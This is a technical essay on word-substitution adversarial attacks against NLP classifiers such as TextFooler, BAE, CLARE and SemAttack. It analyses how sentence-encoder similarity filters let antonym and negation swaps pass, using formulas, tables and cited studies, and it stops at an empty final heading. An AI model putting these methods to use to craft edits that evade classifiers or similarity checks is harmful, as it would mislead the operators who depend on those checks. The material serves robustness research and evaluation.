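Replacing one word in a 40-word news item with a completely unrelated one leaves the similarity at 0.975, so a threshold that rejects this swap must be in the narrow range between 0.975 and 1. The effects of several swaps add up, so k swaps in a text of n words give a similarity of 1 − k(1 − c)/n, where c is the cosine between each original word and its replacement. A few harmless swaps can therefore lower the score as much as one that ruins the meaning.

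Real encoders differ from the toy model in several ways, and some of the differences make the problem worse. Word vectors usually overlap to some extent. If every two words have a cosine of a, including w' and the unchanged words, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − c) / (n(1 + (n − 1)a))

If any two word vectors have a cosine of 0.1 instead of 0, replacing one word in a 15-word sentence with an unrelated word gives a cosine of 0.975 between the two sentence embeddings, instead of 0.933. The word vectors all lean in a common direction, and their sum lies closer to that direction than any single vector does, so changing one word lowers the cosine less.

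Other differences can make a swap lower the similarity more. Vectors can have different lengths, so an encoder can give an important word more weight in the sum. In the averaging version of USE, a swap in the middle of a 15-word text changes three of the 29 vectors, one for the word and two for the adjacent pairs that contain it. An unrelated replacement could therefore lower the cosine between the original and edited averages to about 0.90. The layers after the average can then enlarge or shrink the difference.

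The transformer departs furthest from the toy model because each word's vector depends on the other words. Swapping "good" for "bad" could in principle change every vector in the sum. The design allows an encoder to respond strongly to a single word, but the encoder would have to learn to do so, and most of its training does not reward this.

### The 15-word window and one threshold on three scales

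TextFooler reduces the dilution by comparing only part of the text. According to Chiang and Lee, both TextFooler and BAE compare a 15-word window, made up of the swapped word and the seven words on each side, with the matching window in the other version. In the toy model, swapping an unrelated word into a 200-word review then gives a score of 0.933 instead of 0.995. BERT-Attack compares whole texts, so its filter weakens as texts get longer.

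Using a window has drawbacks too. If an attack changes a person's name, the filter can't detect a conflict with a mention of that person 20 words earlier. TextAttack's version of TextFooler is also set to skip texts shorter than the window, so very short reviews get no USE check.

The sources disagree about which text supplies the comparison window. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing each edited text with the original, whereas TextAttack's code for the attack compares it with the text before the latest swap. The difference matters when swaps fall close together, because a passage can drift far from the original even if each swap passes the check against the previous version.

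TextFooler's sentence threshold appears as 0.5, 0.841 or 0.878, depending on the source. These are the same cut-off on three different scales. A comment in TextAttack's code explains that TextFooler's program computes the angular similarity but leaves out the division by π. Its test is therefore

1 − arccos(s) ≥ 0.5

where s is the cosine between the two windows. The angle can be at most 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°. A cosine of cos(0.5) = 0.878 corresponds to this angle, and so does a correctly computed angular similarity of 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841.

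| Scale | Value at the cut-off | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − angle | 0.5 | TextFooler's program |
| 1 − angle/π | 0.841 | TextAttack |
| Cosine | 0.878 | Chiang and Lee |

The missing π makes the filter much stricter. With the division by π in place, a threshold of 0.5 would allow angles up to 90°, a cosine of 0, so copying 0.5 into a correct implementation effectively disables the filter and lets almost any edit pass. Using 0.841 as a cosine threshold is a smaller mistake, which loosens the limit from 28.6° to about 33°.

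BAE's threshold may have been mislabeled in the same way. Garg and Ramakrishnan report a cosine of 0.8, but Chiang and Lee list 0.936. The conversion that turns 0.5 into 0.841 turns 0.8 into 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936, so 0.936 looks like an angular similarity mislabeled as a cosine. If so, the equivalent cosine is cos(0.2) = 0.980. Cosine thresholds of 0.8, 0.936 and 0.980 allow angles of up to about 37°, 21° and 11°, so attacks compared at "the same threshold" can easily have different limits.

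Even at its actual threshold of 0.878, TextFooler's filter rejects few single-word swaps in the toy model. In a 15-word sentence, it accepts any replacement whose cosine with the original word is above −0.83. Counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart once their cosine reaches 0, and swapping a word for an antonym at that cosine scores 0.933, which passes the filter. The stricter version of TextFooler has a sentence threshold of 0.98, which in the toy model requires a word cosine of at least 0.70. That would exclude many words, but also synonyms with more distant vectors.

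### Ten swaps of six kinds

Chiang and Lee tested how USE responds to good and bad swaps in real text. They reused the AG-News items from their test of counter-fitted vectors, in which TextFooler had changed about nine words out of 39 on average. For each item, they put the changed positions in random order and built a series of texts with one swap, two swaps, and so on up to ten. Each series used one of the six kinds of replacement from the earlier test: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the word, random frequent words, and random rare words. After each swap, they computed the USE cosine between the 15-word windows around the swapped position in the edited and original texts.

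Similarity scores fell as the number of swaps grew, but the kind of swap made less difference than it should have. Scores for antonyms followed almost the same curve as scores for synonyms. Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as those for the right one. Other forms of the same word scored highest, as they do with counter-fitted vectors. Swapping in random frequent words (roughly the 50th to the 550th most common in the training data) still gave an average cosine of about 0.80 or higher, while attacks typically set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower.

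This result suggests that USE is even less sensitive than the toy model. If ten swaps are spread evenly over a 39-word item, about four fall inside any one window. In the toy model, four unrelated words out of 15 would lower the cosine to about 0.73. This estimate is rough because items with room for ten swaps are probably longer than average, but a 50-word item would still give only about 0.76. One possible explanation is that word vectors overlap, so each swap counts for less.

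The scores also vary from text to text, which the averages don't show. Chiang and Lee plotted the full distributions after one swap and after eight, and found that the distributions for different kinds of swap overlapped heavily. Even where two averages differ, a threshold between them would reject many good swaps and accept many bad ones.

Comparing whole news items instead of windows gave much higher similarities and separated the kinds of swap no better, as the dilution formula predicts.

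Chiang and Lee then repeated the windowed test with four other encoders. Two gave results much like USE's: all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which was trained on a billion text pairs, and all-mpnet-base-v2, the top-ranked model in a widely used library of sentence encoders. More training data and a better general ranking didn't solve the problem. The other two, small models fine-tuned on the STS Benchmark, gave antonyms noticeably lower scores than synonyms, although the publisher of one warned that its embeddings were of low quality. The DistilBERT model, which the A2T attack uses as its filter, still couldn't separate right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones very well.

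Some training makes antonyms easier to detect, so the failure is not inherent to sentence vectors. According to Chiang and Lee, it occurs because most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences with nearly the same words. Separating word senses seems to be harder, and none of the five encoders could do it reliably.

For TextFooler, USE adds little protection where it is most needed. The counter-fitted vectors already separate listed antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly, and wrong-sense synonyms can pass both filters. BAE is more vulnerable to changes in meaning because it doesn't use counter-fitted vectors to screen BERT's predictions. If BERT predicts "bad" as a replacement for "good", USE is the only check on meaning.

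### Antonyms and negation in newer encoders

USE dates from 2018, and later encoders are much better at general tasks such as search. Two studies from 2025 tested whether the later encoders are also better at detecting a reversal of meaning.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) built a test from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. For each pair, their program converts one sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. The new sentence, called a foil, has nearly the same wording as the original but a different meaning. An encoder passes if it puts the original closer to its paraphrase than to the foil. The test includes only foils that a separate model judged with more than 90% confidence to contradict the original. Two people checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least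 98% of them.

| Change | Cases where the foil scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its antonym | 31.0% |
| Adding a negation | 29.2% |
| Swapping two participants or concepts | 20.8% |
| Deleting a detail | 10.3% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.7% |

These figures combine the results of 29 encoders. The encoders failed most often on the antonym edit, which is also the closest to an adversarial word substitution.

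Many encoders scored above 0.9 on a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy when a sentence and its paraphrase shared most of their words. On paraphrases from ChatGPT that used quite different words, the best encoder, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80. A compressed relative of USE scored 0.44, and a model that averages static word vectors scored lowest, at 0.34. This suggests that the encoders rely heavily on shared words.

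An attack's filter compares one edited text with a threshold, rather than choosing between a paraphrase and a foil. But the results still show why no general-purpose threshold is likely to work. A threshold low enough to accept a true paraphrase in new wording will often accept a sentence that keeps the original wording but reverses the meaning. A higher threshold suits word substitutions better, since they keep most of the wording, but it then has to separate good substitutions from bad ones in the range where Chiang and Lee found heavy overlap.

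General rankings are a poor guide to this ability. Li and colleagues compared their results with MTEB, a public leaderboard that covers many tasks, and found a rank correlation of only 0.54. The highest-ranked of the leaderboard's smaller models in October 2024 came about 20th out of 29 in their test.

Cao examined how eight recent general-purpose encoders handle negation, using two older ones, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-roBERTa-large-v1, for comparison. In one example, people rated the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of the nine encoders shown for this example gave the first headline a higher similarity to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

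Across the STS Benchmark, a sentence and its negation scored about as high as sentence pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly or mostly equivalent. Cao tested the encoders on choosing between a close paraphrase and a simple negation. The newer encoders chose correctly 77% of the time on average and the older ones 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap between newer and older encoders was much wider on SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negations with antonyms. The encoder has to pick the one true paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates. In a made-up example, "The room was not clean" means much the same as "The room was dirty", but a model that counts shared words would score "The room was clean" and "The room was not dirty" at least as high. The newer encoders averaged 58.64% accuracy, ranging from 47% to 69%. The two older ones averaged 33.32%, almost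 exactly the 33.33% expected from guessing. One of them was all-mpnet-base-v2, which had also failed in Chiang and Lee's test.

Cao also tested three encoders built from large language models, which have up to about seven billion parameters, compared with a few hundred million for the others. They averaged 65% on SemAntoNeg, about six points more than the newer encoders of ordinary size. Nearly all of this advantage came from one model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which scored 82%. SFR-Embedding-2_R, which is about as large, scored 59%, and the third model scored 55%, so building an encoder from a large language model doesn't by itself make it sensitive to negation.

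Cosine similarity is part of the problem. The cosine between two vectors is a sum of contributions from each coordinate, and Cao measured how much each coordinate helps to separate paraphrases from negations. For coordinate k, this measure, v_k, is the coordinate's average contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase minus its average contribution to the cosine with the negation. Without changing the encoder, Cao rescales these values so that the largest is 1 and gives each coordinate a weight proportional to e^(a·v_k), where a controls how strongly the weights favour the useful coordinates.

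With weights learned from only 200 examples, the newer encoders' average on SemAntoNeg rose from 59% to 74%. The vectors must therefore have contained information about negation and antonyms that plain cosine largely obscured. Weights learned from simple negations reduced agreement with human ratings on the STS Benchmark by about one point, which fits Cao's view that those ratings mostly reflect topic. Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters and plain cosine for the rest. The best encoder in the study, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 87% on SemAntoNeg with weights, so it still chose the wrong sentence about one time in eight.

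## Contextual word vectors and fit to the surrounding text

A transformer encoder computes a vector for each word before combining them into one vector for the text. These word vectors are called contextual because a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. An attack that compares them directly avoids averaging the changed word with the unchanged ones. It might also be able to accept "commend" as a replacement for "recommend" in a film review but "urge" in a travel agent's advice, which static vectors don't allow.

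Attacks more often use the same models to predict which words would fit in a gap. This doesn't test whether an edit preserves the meaning, since "The film was good" and "The film was bad" are equally fluent.

### How a word's vector comes to depend on its sentence

BERT starts with one fixed vector for each word, much as a static model does, and adds another that marks the word's position. It then updates the vectors in a series of layers. In simplified form, each layer does this at every position i:

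h_i ← h_i + Σ_j a_ij V h_j

Here h_i is the current vector at position i, V is a matrix learned in training, and the weights a_ij add up to 1. The model computes each weight from the vectors at positions i and j, so the information added to the vector for "recommend" depends on the surrounding words. In "I highly recommend it", that information can come from "highly", and in the other sentence it can come from "travel" and "agent". After several layers, the two vectors for "recommend" differ. The one from the review could be closer to "commend", and the other could be closer to "urge".

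Using contextual vectors doesn't guarantee that the ranking of candidate replacements will depend on the sentence. Suppose a contextual vector were the sum of a fixed word part and a context part, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Replacing the word would leave the context part unchanged, and the cosine between the old and new vectors would be (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine between the two word parts. An unrelated word would score 0.5 instead of 0, and the candidates would have the same ranking in every sentence. For the vectors to separate "commend" from "urge" according to context, the surrounding text has to change how they represent the word itself. A transformer can do this because its attention weights depend on the word and its neighbours together, but only experiments can show how well a particular model does it.

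### Predicting a word for the gap

A masked language model converts the final vector at a position into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If the program hides the original word w first, the probability of a replacement z depends only on the rest of the text, so it is the same whether w was "good" or "terrible". This probability therefore can't measure whether replacing w with z preserves meaning.

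BAE and CLARE both hide the word, while BERT-Attack leaves it visible. CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, sets an explicit threshold for fit. It uses a compressed version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and builds the candidate set

Z = { z : p(z | text with the gap) > 0.005 and sim(x, x_z) > 0.7 }

where x_z is the text with z in the gap and sim is the USE similarity. Fewer than 200 words can pass the first test, because the probabilities add up to 1. On average, 42 of the 50,265 items in the vocabulary pass both. CLARE then picks the candidate that most lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, kept both thresholds in their own attack and changed the search.

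Neither threshold is likely to stop "bad" from replacing "good". "Bad" fits the surrounding text, and changing one word barely affects the USE similarity score. In a sentiment task, an antonym is also very effective at lowering confidence in the correct label, so the last step tends to select it.

CLARE can also insert a word or merge two words into one. It allows only one action per position, to prevent sequences such as merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston". But the first merge alone changes the facts, and "Seattle" fits most of the places where "New York" does.

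BAE relies on USE alone to check meaning. According to an email from Garg and Ramakrishnan, included in the comments in TextAttack's version of the attack, BAE's own program lowers the similarity threshold to 0.1 for texts shorter than its 15-word window. That threshold accepts almost anything. Their own example of a sentence whose meaning a swap could change, "The food was good", has four words, so the filter would almost certainly allow "bad" to replace "good". The program also compares each edit with the text just before that edit, so the meaning can drift over several swaps.

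The comments also confirm that the 0.936 listed for BAE is an angular similarity. But TextAttack's code uses it as a cosine threshold, which makes its filter looser than BAE's own.

BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible, so that word can influence the prediction. Li and colleagues also chose this method for speed, since one run of BERT gives candidates for every position, while masking needs a new run for each word. But these candidates don't reflect swaps the attack has already made. BAE masks a position in the altered text each time, so its later candidates do fit the earlier swaps, including any that changed the meaning.

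Predicting words in context makes the edits more fluent. The CLARE paper compares attacks on AG-News items by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, and the unedited items scored 62.8.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
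| TextFooler with a fluency filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| CLARE | 65.3% | 5.9% | 82.9 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 79.1% for CLARE on the same collection. The fluency filter cut TextFooler's success rate by more than half, which suggests that many of the attack's successful edits depended on words that don't fit their sentences. CLARE avoids this problem, but the only column that concerns meaning is the USE score, which doesn't reliably separate good swaps from bad ones.

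### What the candidate sets contain

Chiang and Lee compared the three sources of candidates. For each word that TextFooler had changed in the AG-News items, they collected the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, BERT's top 30 predictions with the word hidden, and its top 30 with the word visible. They used WordNet to sort the candidates by kind. The table shows the average number of each kind in a set of 30.

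| Source | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

With the word hidden, BERT suggested about four right-sense synonyms for every three antonyms. It suggested more synonyms and more antonyms when the word was visible, as one would expect if seeing the original word makes BERT favour related words of every kind. The counter-fitted sets contained no antonyms.

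By this count, access to context hardly helps BERT choose synonyms for the right sense. Right-sense synonyms made up about 18% of all the synonyms among counter-fitted neighbours, compared with 18% for BERT with the word hidden and 19% with it visible. The program that assigned the senses makes mistakes, which would tend to hide a real difference, but the figures give no sign of a large one.

The comparison slightly favours counter-fitted vectors because it covers only words that TextFooler replaced, and each of these had at least one counter-fitted neighbour close enough to pass TextFooler's threshold.

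The larger uncertainty is in the "other" column, which contains more than 90% of the candidates from every source, because no human judged these words. Chiang and Lee consider them mostly unrelated to the originals, and many clearly are. For "Private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", BERT's suggestions with the word hidden included "google", "ukrainian" and "baltimore". With the word visible, they included "independent", which is close, and "public", which reverses the meaning. The counter-fitted neighbours included "Soldier", from the military sense of "private".

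For "Sets", however, the counter-fitted list contained "Gambling" and "Toys", while BERT with the word visible suggested "announces", the good replacement that WordNet misses. The table may therefore understate the quality of BERT's suggestions, particularly with the word visible. Measuring by how much would require human ratings of the "other" words.

Many of these unclassified words also appear in successful attacks. BAE made 2,380 swaps in its attack on a BERT classifier trained on AG-News. Of these, 60 were WordNet synonyms in any sense, 8 were antonyms and 2,128 were "other". One swap changed "Turner Newall", the name of a company, to "Turner network", which is fluent but refers to something else. AG-News sorts items by topic, and replacing a word with its opposite seldom changes the apparent topic, so the small number of antonyms doesn't show that BAE would rarely use them against sentiment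 classifiers.

### What research on lexical substitution adds

Chiang and Lee remark that these problems may be familiar to people who work on lexical substitution. In this task, a program receives a sentence with one marked word and ranks possible replacements. Researchers compare the ranking with replacements that people wrote for that word in that sentence. A good program has to consider both fit and meaning, but it doesn't have to fool a victim model.

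A 2015 method by Melamud, Levy and Dagan, from *A Simple Word Embedding Model for Lexical Substitution*, does this with static vectors. For a candidate s, an original word t and a set C of surrounding words, the score is

[cos(s, t) + Σ_c cos(s, c)] / (|C| + 1), summing over the words c in C

The first term measures how close the substitute is to the original word, and the others measure how well it fits the surrounding words, which have a separate set of vectors. If "commend" and "urge" are equally close to "recommend", their ranking depends on the surrounding words, so it can differ between the review and the travel sentence even though the vectors are static.

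In long contexts, the sum gives too little weight to meaning, because many terms measure fit and only cos(s, t) measures meaning. One version of the method corrects this by giving cos(s, t) as much weight as all the context terms combined. The context terms still can't separate "good" from "bad", which appear in similar contexts, so separating them depends on cos(s, t). Counter-fitted vectors would suit this term well, since they already separate listed antonyms.

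*BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (2019), by Zhou and colleagues, partly hides the word to be replaced by setting a random part of its input vector to zero, so that BERT's prediction depends on both the word and its surroundings. It then puts each candidate into the sentence and measures how much the contextual vectors of all the words change, giving more weight to words that the model links strongly to the changed position. Li and colleagues cite this work in support of leaving the word visible in BERT-Attack, but they didn't adopt the partial masking or the vector comparison, and filtered with USE instead.

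An attack also needs all of its candidates to be good, whereas a program does well at lexical substitution if its highest-ranked words are good. The attack may use any of its 30 or 50 candidates and chooses the one that works best against the victim, so a bad word in thirtieth place can still end up in the adversarial example. Good rankings would therefore help an attack only with a cut-off that excludes the bad candidates.

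### Neighbours among contextual vectors

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) takes its candidates from contextual vectors instead of from BERT's predictions. It selects up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word, runs them through BERT, and stores the word's vector from each sentence. If a word has different meanings, its vectors lie in different places.

To replace a word, SemAttack computes the word's vector in the text under attack and finds the nearest stored vectors. It keeps the words that appear among these neighbours more often than a set threshold. The neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" and "saw" in the sentence "You don't know what I've experienced here", and "skilled" and "trained" in "They need to hire experienced sales rep".

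This method also avoids inflating the similarity of two words by comparing them in the same position. In the simple model of a vector as a word part plus a context part, any two words in the same position share the context part, which raises their similarity. SemAttack's stored vectors come from other sentences, so context raises a candidate's similarity only if those sentences resemble the text under attack.

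Words used in similar ways can still differ in meaning. The published diagram of neighbours places "supervised" near the adjective "experienced", although a supervised sales rep may well be inexperienced. The frequency threshold removes stray neighbours, but an antonym that often appears in similar sentences could easily pass it. BERT's training does little to prevent this because it rewards predicting words from their surroundings.

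SemAttack can also draw candidates from typing errors and from WordNet. Its WordNet option keeps only synonyms for the word's most common part of speech, regardless of the sentence. The context-sensitive step only supplies candidates. The search then uses the victim model's own input vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. It looks for the smallest change to these vectors that produces the wrong label and replaces each changed vector with the nearest permitted word. Wang and colleagues report that this lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on five-star restaurant reviews from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words.

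### BERTScore

BERTScore uses contextual vectors to compare two whole texts. Its makers designed it to grade computer-generated text, such as a translation, against a version written by a person. Let x_i be the vectors for the words of the original and y_j those for the edited text, all scaled to length 1 so that a dot product is a cosine. Then

R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j)

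F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of words. Recall, R, finds the best match in the edited text for each original word and averages the results. Precision, P, does the same in the other direction, and F1 combines the two. (The program actually matches the units that BERT splits text into, which are sometimes parts of words.)

The table shows invented cosine similarities for a swap of "good" for "bad", with words from the original text in the rows and words from the edited text in the columns.

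| | the | film | was | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| **film** | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| **was** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| **good** | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The highest value in every row and column is on the diagonal, so R, P and F1 are all (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.96 + 0.80)/4 = 0.92. Whenever each word's best match is in the same position, as here, the score is

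1 − (1/n) Σ_i (1 − c_i)

where n is the number of words and c_i is the cosine between the old and new vectors at position i. If the unchanged words kept exactly the same vectors, this would be 1 − (1 − c)/n, the toy model's formula for averaged word vectors. The same swap would then score 0.995 in a 40-word text. BERTScore can do better than averaging static vectors because the unchanged words may also move. In the table they account for 0.12 of the total shortfall of 0.32.

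A word can match a word at any position in the other text, which sometimes hides part of a change. Suppose an attack turns "a great film with a great cast" into "a great film with a dull cast". The second "great" in the original can match the "great" that remains in the edited text. If that match scores 0.90, the best match for "dull" scores 0.60, and all the other words score 1, then recall is 0.986, precision is 0.943 and F1 is 0.964, so recall alone would miss most of the damage.

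BERTScore has an option that gives rare words more weight, so that "dull" counts for more than "with". Another option rescales the scores, because even unrelated texts can get high ones. It replaces F1 with (F1 − b)/(1 − b), where b is a baseline. With a baseline of 0.85, a score of 0.92 becomes 0.47, and any threshold set on the raw scores needs the same conversion.

### Vectors from large language models

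BERTScore would be a better filter if an antonym changed the vectors of the unchanged words more than a synonym did. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* with two small encoders, SimCSE and Sentence-BERT, and five large language models. They chose 1,200 words as anchors and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write sentences containing them. They then replaced a word before the anchor with a synonym or an antonym, or added a negation, and measured the angle between the unchanged anchor's vectors before and after the edit.

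| Model | After a synonym | After an antonym | After a negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 9.9° | 22.3° | 29.1° |
| Sentence-BERT | 10.7° | 18.5° | 24.4° |
| OpenELM | 10.3° | 16.9° | 20.2° |
| Mistral | 15.1° | 23.0° | 28.8° |
| LLaMA 2 | 15.2° | 22.2° | 28.9° |
| LLaMA 3 | 15.3° | 22.9° | 30.4° |
| OLMo | 16.5° | 25.1° | 31.5° |

In every model, antonyms moved the anchor about 1.5 to 2.3 times as far as synonyms did, so the unchanged words carry some information about whether an edit preserved the meaning. But Mahajan and colleagues expected larger angles for antonyms and negations, and suggest that the heavy word overlap between the sentences keeps them small. Whether a threshold would work depends on how much the results for individual sentences overlap, which the published averages don't show. A threshold also wouldn't transfer between models, because OLMo's average angle for synonyms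 is almost the same as OpenELM's for antonyms.

The large models did worse when the comparison used whole-sentence vectors. SimCSE's average angle was 9.4° after a synonym swap and 21.0° after an antonym swap, while OpenELM's averages were 8.6° and 9.9° (cosines of 0.989 and 0.985). Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the small encoders benefit from contrastive training, which trains a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts dissimilar ones, whereas the large models were trained to generate text.

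Another reason to be careful with large language models here is that the ones in this test process text from left to right, so a word's vector depends only on that word and those before it. This is why Mahajan and colleagues made every replacement before the anchor. If BERTScore used such a model, swapping the last word of "The film was good" would leave the vectors of the other three words unchanged, so only the swapped word could lower the score.

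The evidence on word senses is harder to interpret. Anchors used in different senses had vectors 46° to 64° apart on average, compared with 25° to 43° when the sentences were paraphrases of each other. We would expect this gap if the vectors separate senses, but the sentences with different senses also described different things. Without a set of unrelated sentences that use a word in the same sense, it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the sense and how much from the rest of the sentence.

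Mahajan and colleagues also tested 13 models on single words without a surrounding sentence. Several of the large models, including OpenELM and LLaMA, gave random pairs of words higher cosine similarities than the older models did. Word2Vec (an early set of static vectors), GloVe, Sentence-BERT and Google's PaLM embedding model separated related words from unrelated ones most clearly. OpenELM and OpenAI's ADA had trouble separating them, so a larger model doesn't necessarily provide a better list of neighbours.

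A large model's vector for a word on its own can also be very different from its vector for the same word in a sentence. In LLaMA 2, the two were 82° apart on average in the synonym test, a cosine of about 0.14. An attack that collected its candidates by giving LLaMA 2 one word at a time would compare vectors very different from those the model computes for words in the text.

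## How an attack's search finds the measure's errors

Researchers usually test a similarity measure on text pairs collected in advance. An attack makes its own pairs by trying many edits and keeping those that the measure accepts as similar enough. Edits that the measure wrongly accepts therefore make up a larger share of the edits kept than of the edits tried. A measure can do well on ordinary sentence pairs and still be wrong about most of the edits it accepts during an attack.

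### Few valid candidates, an imperfect filter

Suppose an attack has 30 candidates for a word, and only one of them is valid. The filter is fairly good: it passes 90% of valid candidates and 10% of invalid ones. On average it lets through 0.9 valid and 2.9 invalid candidates, so the valid share of what passes is

0.9 / (0.9 + 2.9) ≈ 24%

The figure of one valid candidate in 30 is invented, but it isn't pessimistic. Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.22 synonyms with the right sense among 30 counter-fitted neighbours, although their count misses good replacements that WordNet doesn't list. The assumption that the filter passes 10% of invalid candidates may be optimistic. When Li and colleagues tested 29 encoders, about 31% of the antonym edits scored at least as high as a true paraphrase. If the filter passed 30% of invalid candidates, only 9% of the candidates that passed would be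 valid.

A filter that passed 90% of the good candidates could let through only about 0.34% of the bad ones if nine in ten accepted candidates were to be valid. If it let through 10% of the bad ones, as originally assumed, at least one of the 29 would pass with probability 1 − 0.9²⁹, or 95%, so the attack would nearly always have a bad word available. The errors also add up over a text. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG-News item. If each swap had an independent 90% chance of being valid, all nine would be valid in only 39% of items.

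### The victim selects too

An edit that passes the filter must also change the victim's output, and this selects the survivors a second time. It is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of valid to invalid edits:

odds after both steps = (1/29) × (0.9/0.1) × (f_v/f_i)

Here f_v is the chance that a valid edit changes the victim's output, and f_i is the chance that an invalid edit does. The first two factors give odds of 0.31, which correspond to the earlier valid share of 24%. A competent victim should have a lower f_v than f_i, because a real change of meaning often ought to change the answer. If f_v is 5% and f_i is 20%, the odds fall to 0.078 and the valid share to 7%.

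This problem gets worse as the victim classifier gets better. If a classifier never erred on a valid edit, its f_v would be zero, but the attack would still record successes, all of them edits that the filter should have stopped. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the attack success rate "fundamentally flawed" as a measure of an attack, partly because it hides how good the similarity constraint is.

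The two chances should differ widely in sentiment classification, where an antonym often reverses the correct label, and less in topic classification.

### When the attack maximises the score

Some attacks also use the similarity score to choose among the candidates. *PivotAttack* (2026) collects a word's counter-fitted neighbours and, to minimise the change in meaning, picks the one that gives the edited text the highest sentence-embedding cosine with the original. If the scores contain errors, the top candidate may rank first because its score is too high, and a longer list makes a large error more likely. With an encoder like USE, which favours other forms of the same word, this rule would tend to choose "recommends" over "commend".

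Grammar filters have the same problem. The stricter version of TextFooler uses the grammar checker LanguageTool. To test this checker, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it reported no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. The attack's high similarity thresholds favoured replacing a word with another form of the same word, and LanguageTool missed most of the wrong forms, so the search found ungrammatical edits that passed both filters.

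Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe the relation between the two models mathematically. They treat a small edit as a vector u. The victim's internal vector then moves by a squared distance of about uᵀAu, and the similarity model's by about uᵀBu, where the matrices A and B record how strongly each model responds to each direction of change. The attacker wants to move the victim as far as possible for a given movement of the similarity model, so the quantity that matters is

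λ* = max over u of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

which they call the attackability index. Take an invented case with two directions, one that rewords a sentence and one that reverses its meaning. The victim's responses are 1 and 4, since a sentiment classifier ought to react more to a reversal. If the similarity model's responses are also 1 and 4, λ* is 1. If its response to a reversal is only 0.04, λ* is 4/0.04 = 100. The index has risen a hundredfold, and the victim is exactly the same.

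When the similarity model doesn't respond at all to a direction that moves the victim, the ratio is infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule this out by assumption, and in their experiments they add a small constant to B to avoid it. They also call successful attacks "unambiguous evidence of vulnerability". I would accept that only if the similarity model measured the change in meaning correctly.

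Their experiments pair FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, with a small sentence encoder. An edit could turn a rise in profits into a fall while the encoder still scored the two sentences as similar, and FinBERT's changed answer would then be correct. The encoder could realistically make this error, since *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also finds that encoders still handle negation poorly.

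### Second-order adversarial examples

Morris (2020) named this kind of error in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. His main example is a sentence pair from SNLI with the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". The victim correctly predicts that the hypothesis follows from the premise. When an attack changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", the victim's prediction switches to "contradiction" with 99.9% confidence.

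The victim's new answer is correct, but the USE cosine between the two hypotheses is 0.93, above TextFooler's cut-off of 0.878, so attack software with that cut-off would record the answer as an error. The toy model of averaged word vectors gives a cosine of only 0.6 when an attack replaces two of five words with unrelated ones. To reach 0.93 in that model, each new word would need a cosine of 0.825 with the word it replaces.

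Morris calls an edit a first-order adversarial example if it fools the victim and the similarity measure correctly accepts it. A second-order adversarial example fools the measure into accepting an edit that changes the meaning, whether or not it also fools the victim. In another of his examples, the attack changes "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old" in a negative film review. The victim still classifies the review as negative, and USE gives the original and edited versions a similarity score of 0.92.

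Morris blames the similarity measure whenever an edit changes the meaning, but sometimes the classifier is wrong too. If an edit moved the patients in a health story from Singapore to Malaysia, and a classifier then labeled the story as sports, the edit would be invalid but the classifier would still have made a mistake. Invalid edits can therefore reveal a classifier's mistakes, provided that somebody checks the correct label after the edit.

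### Two attacks and a curve

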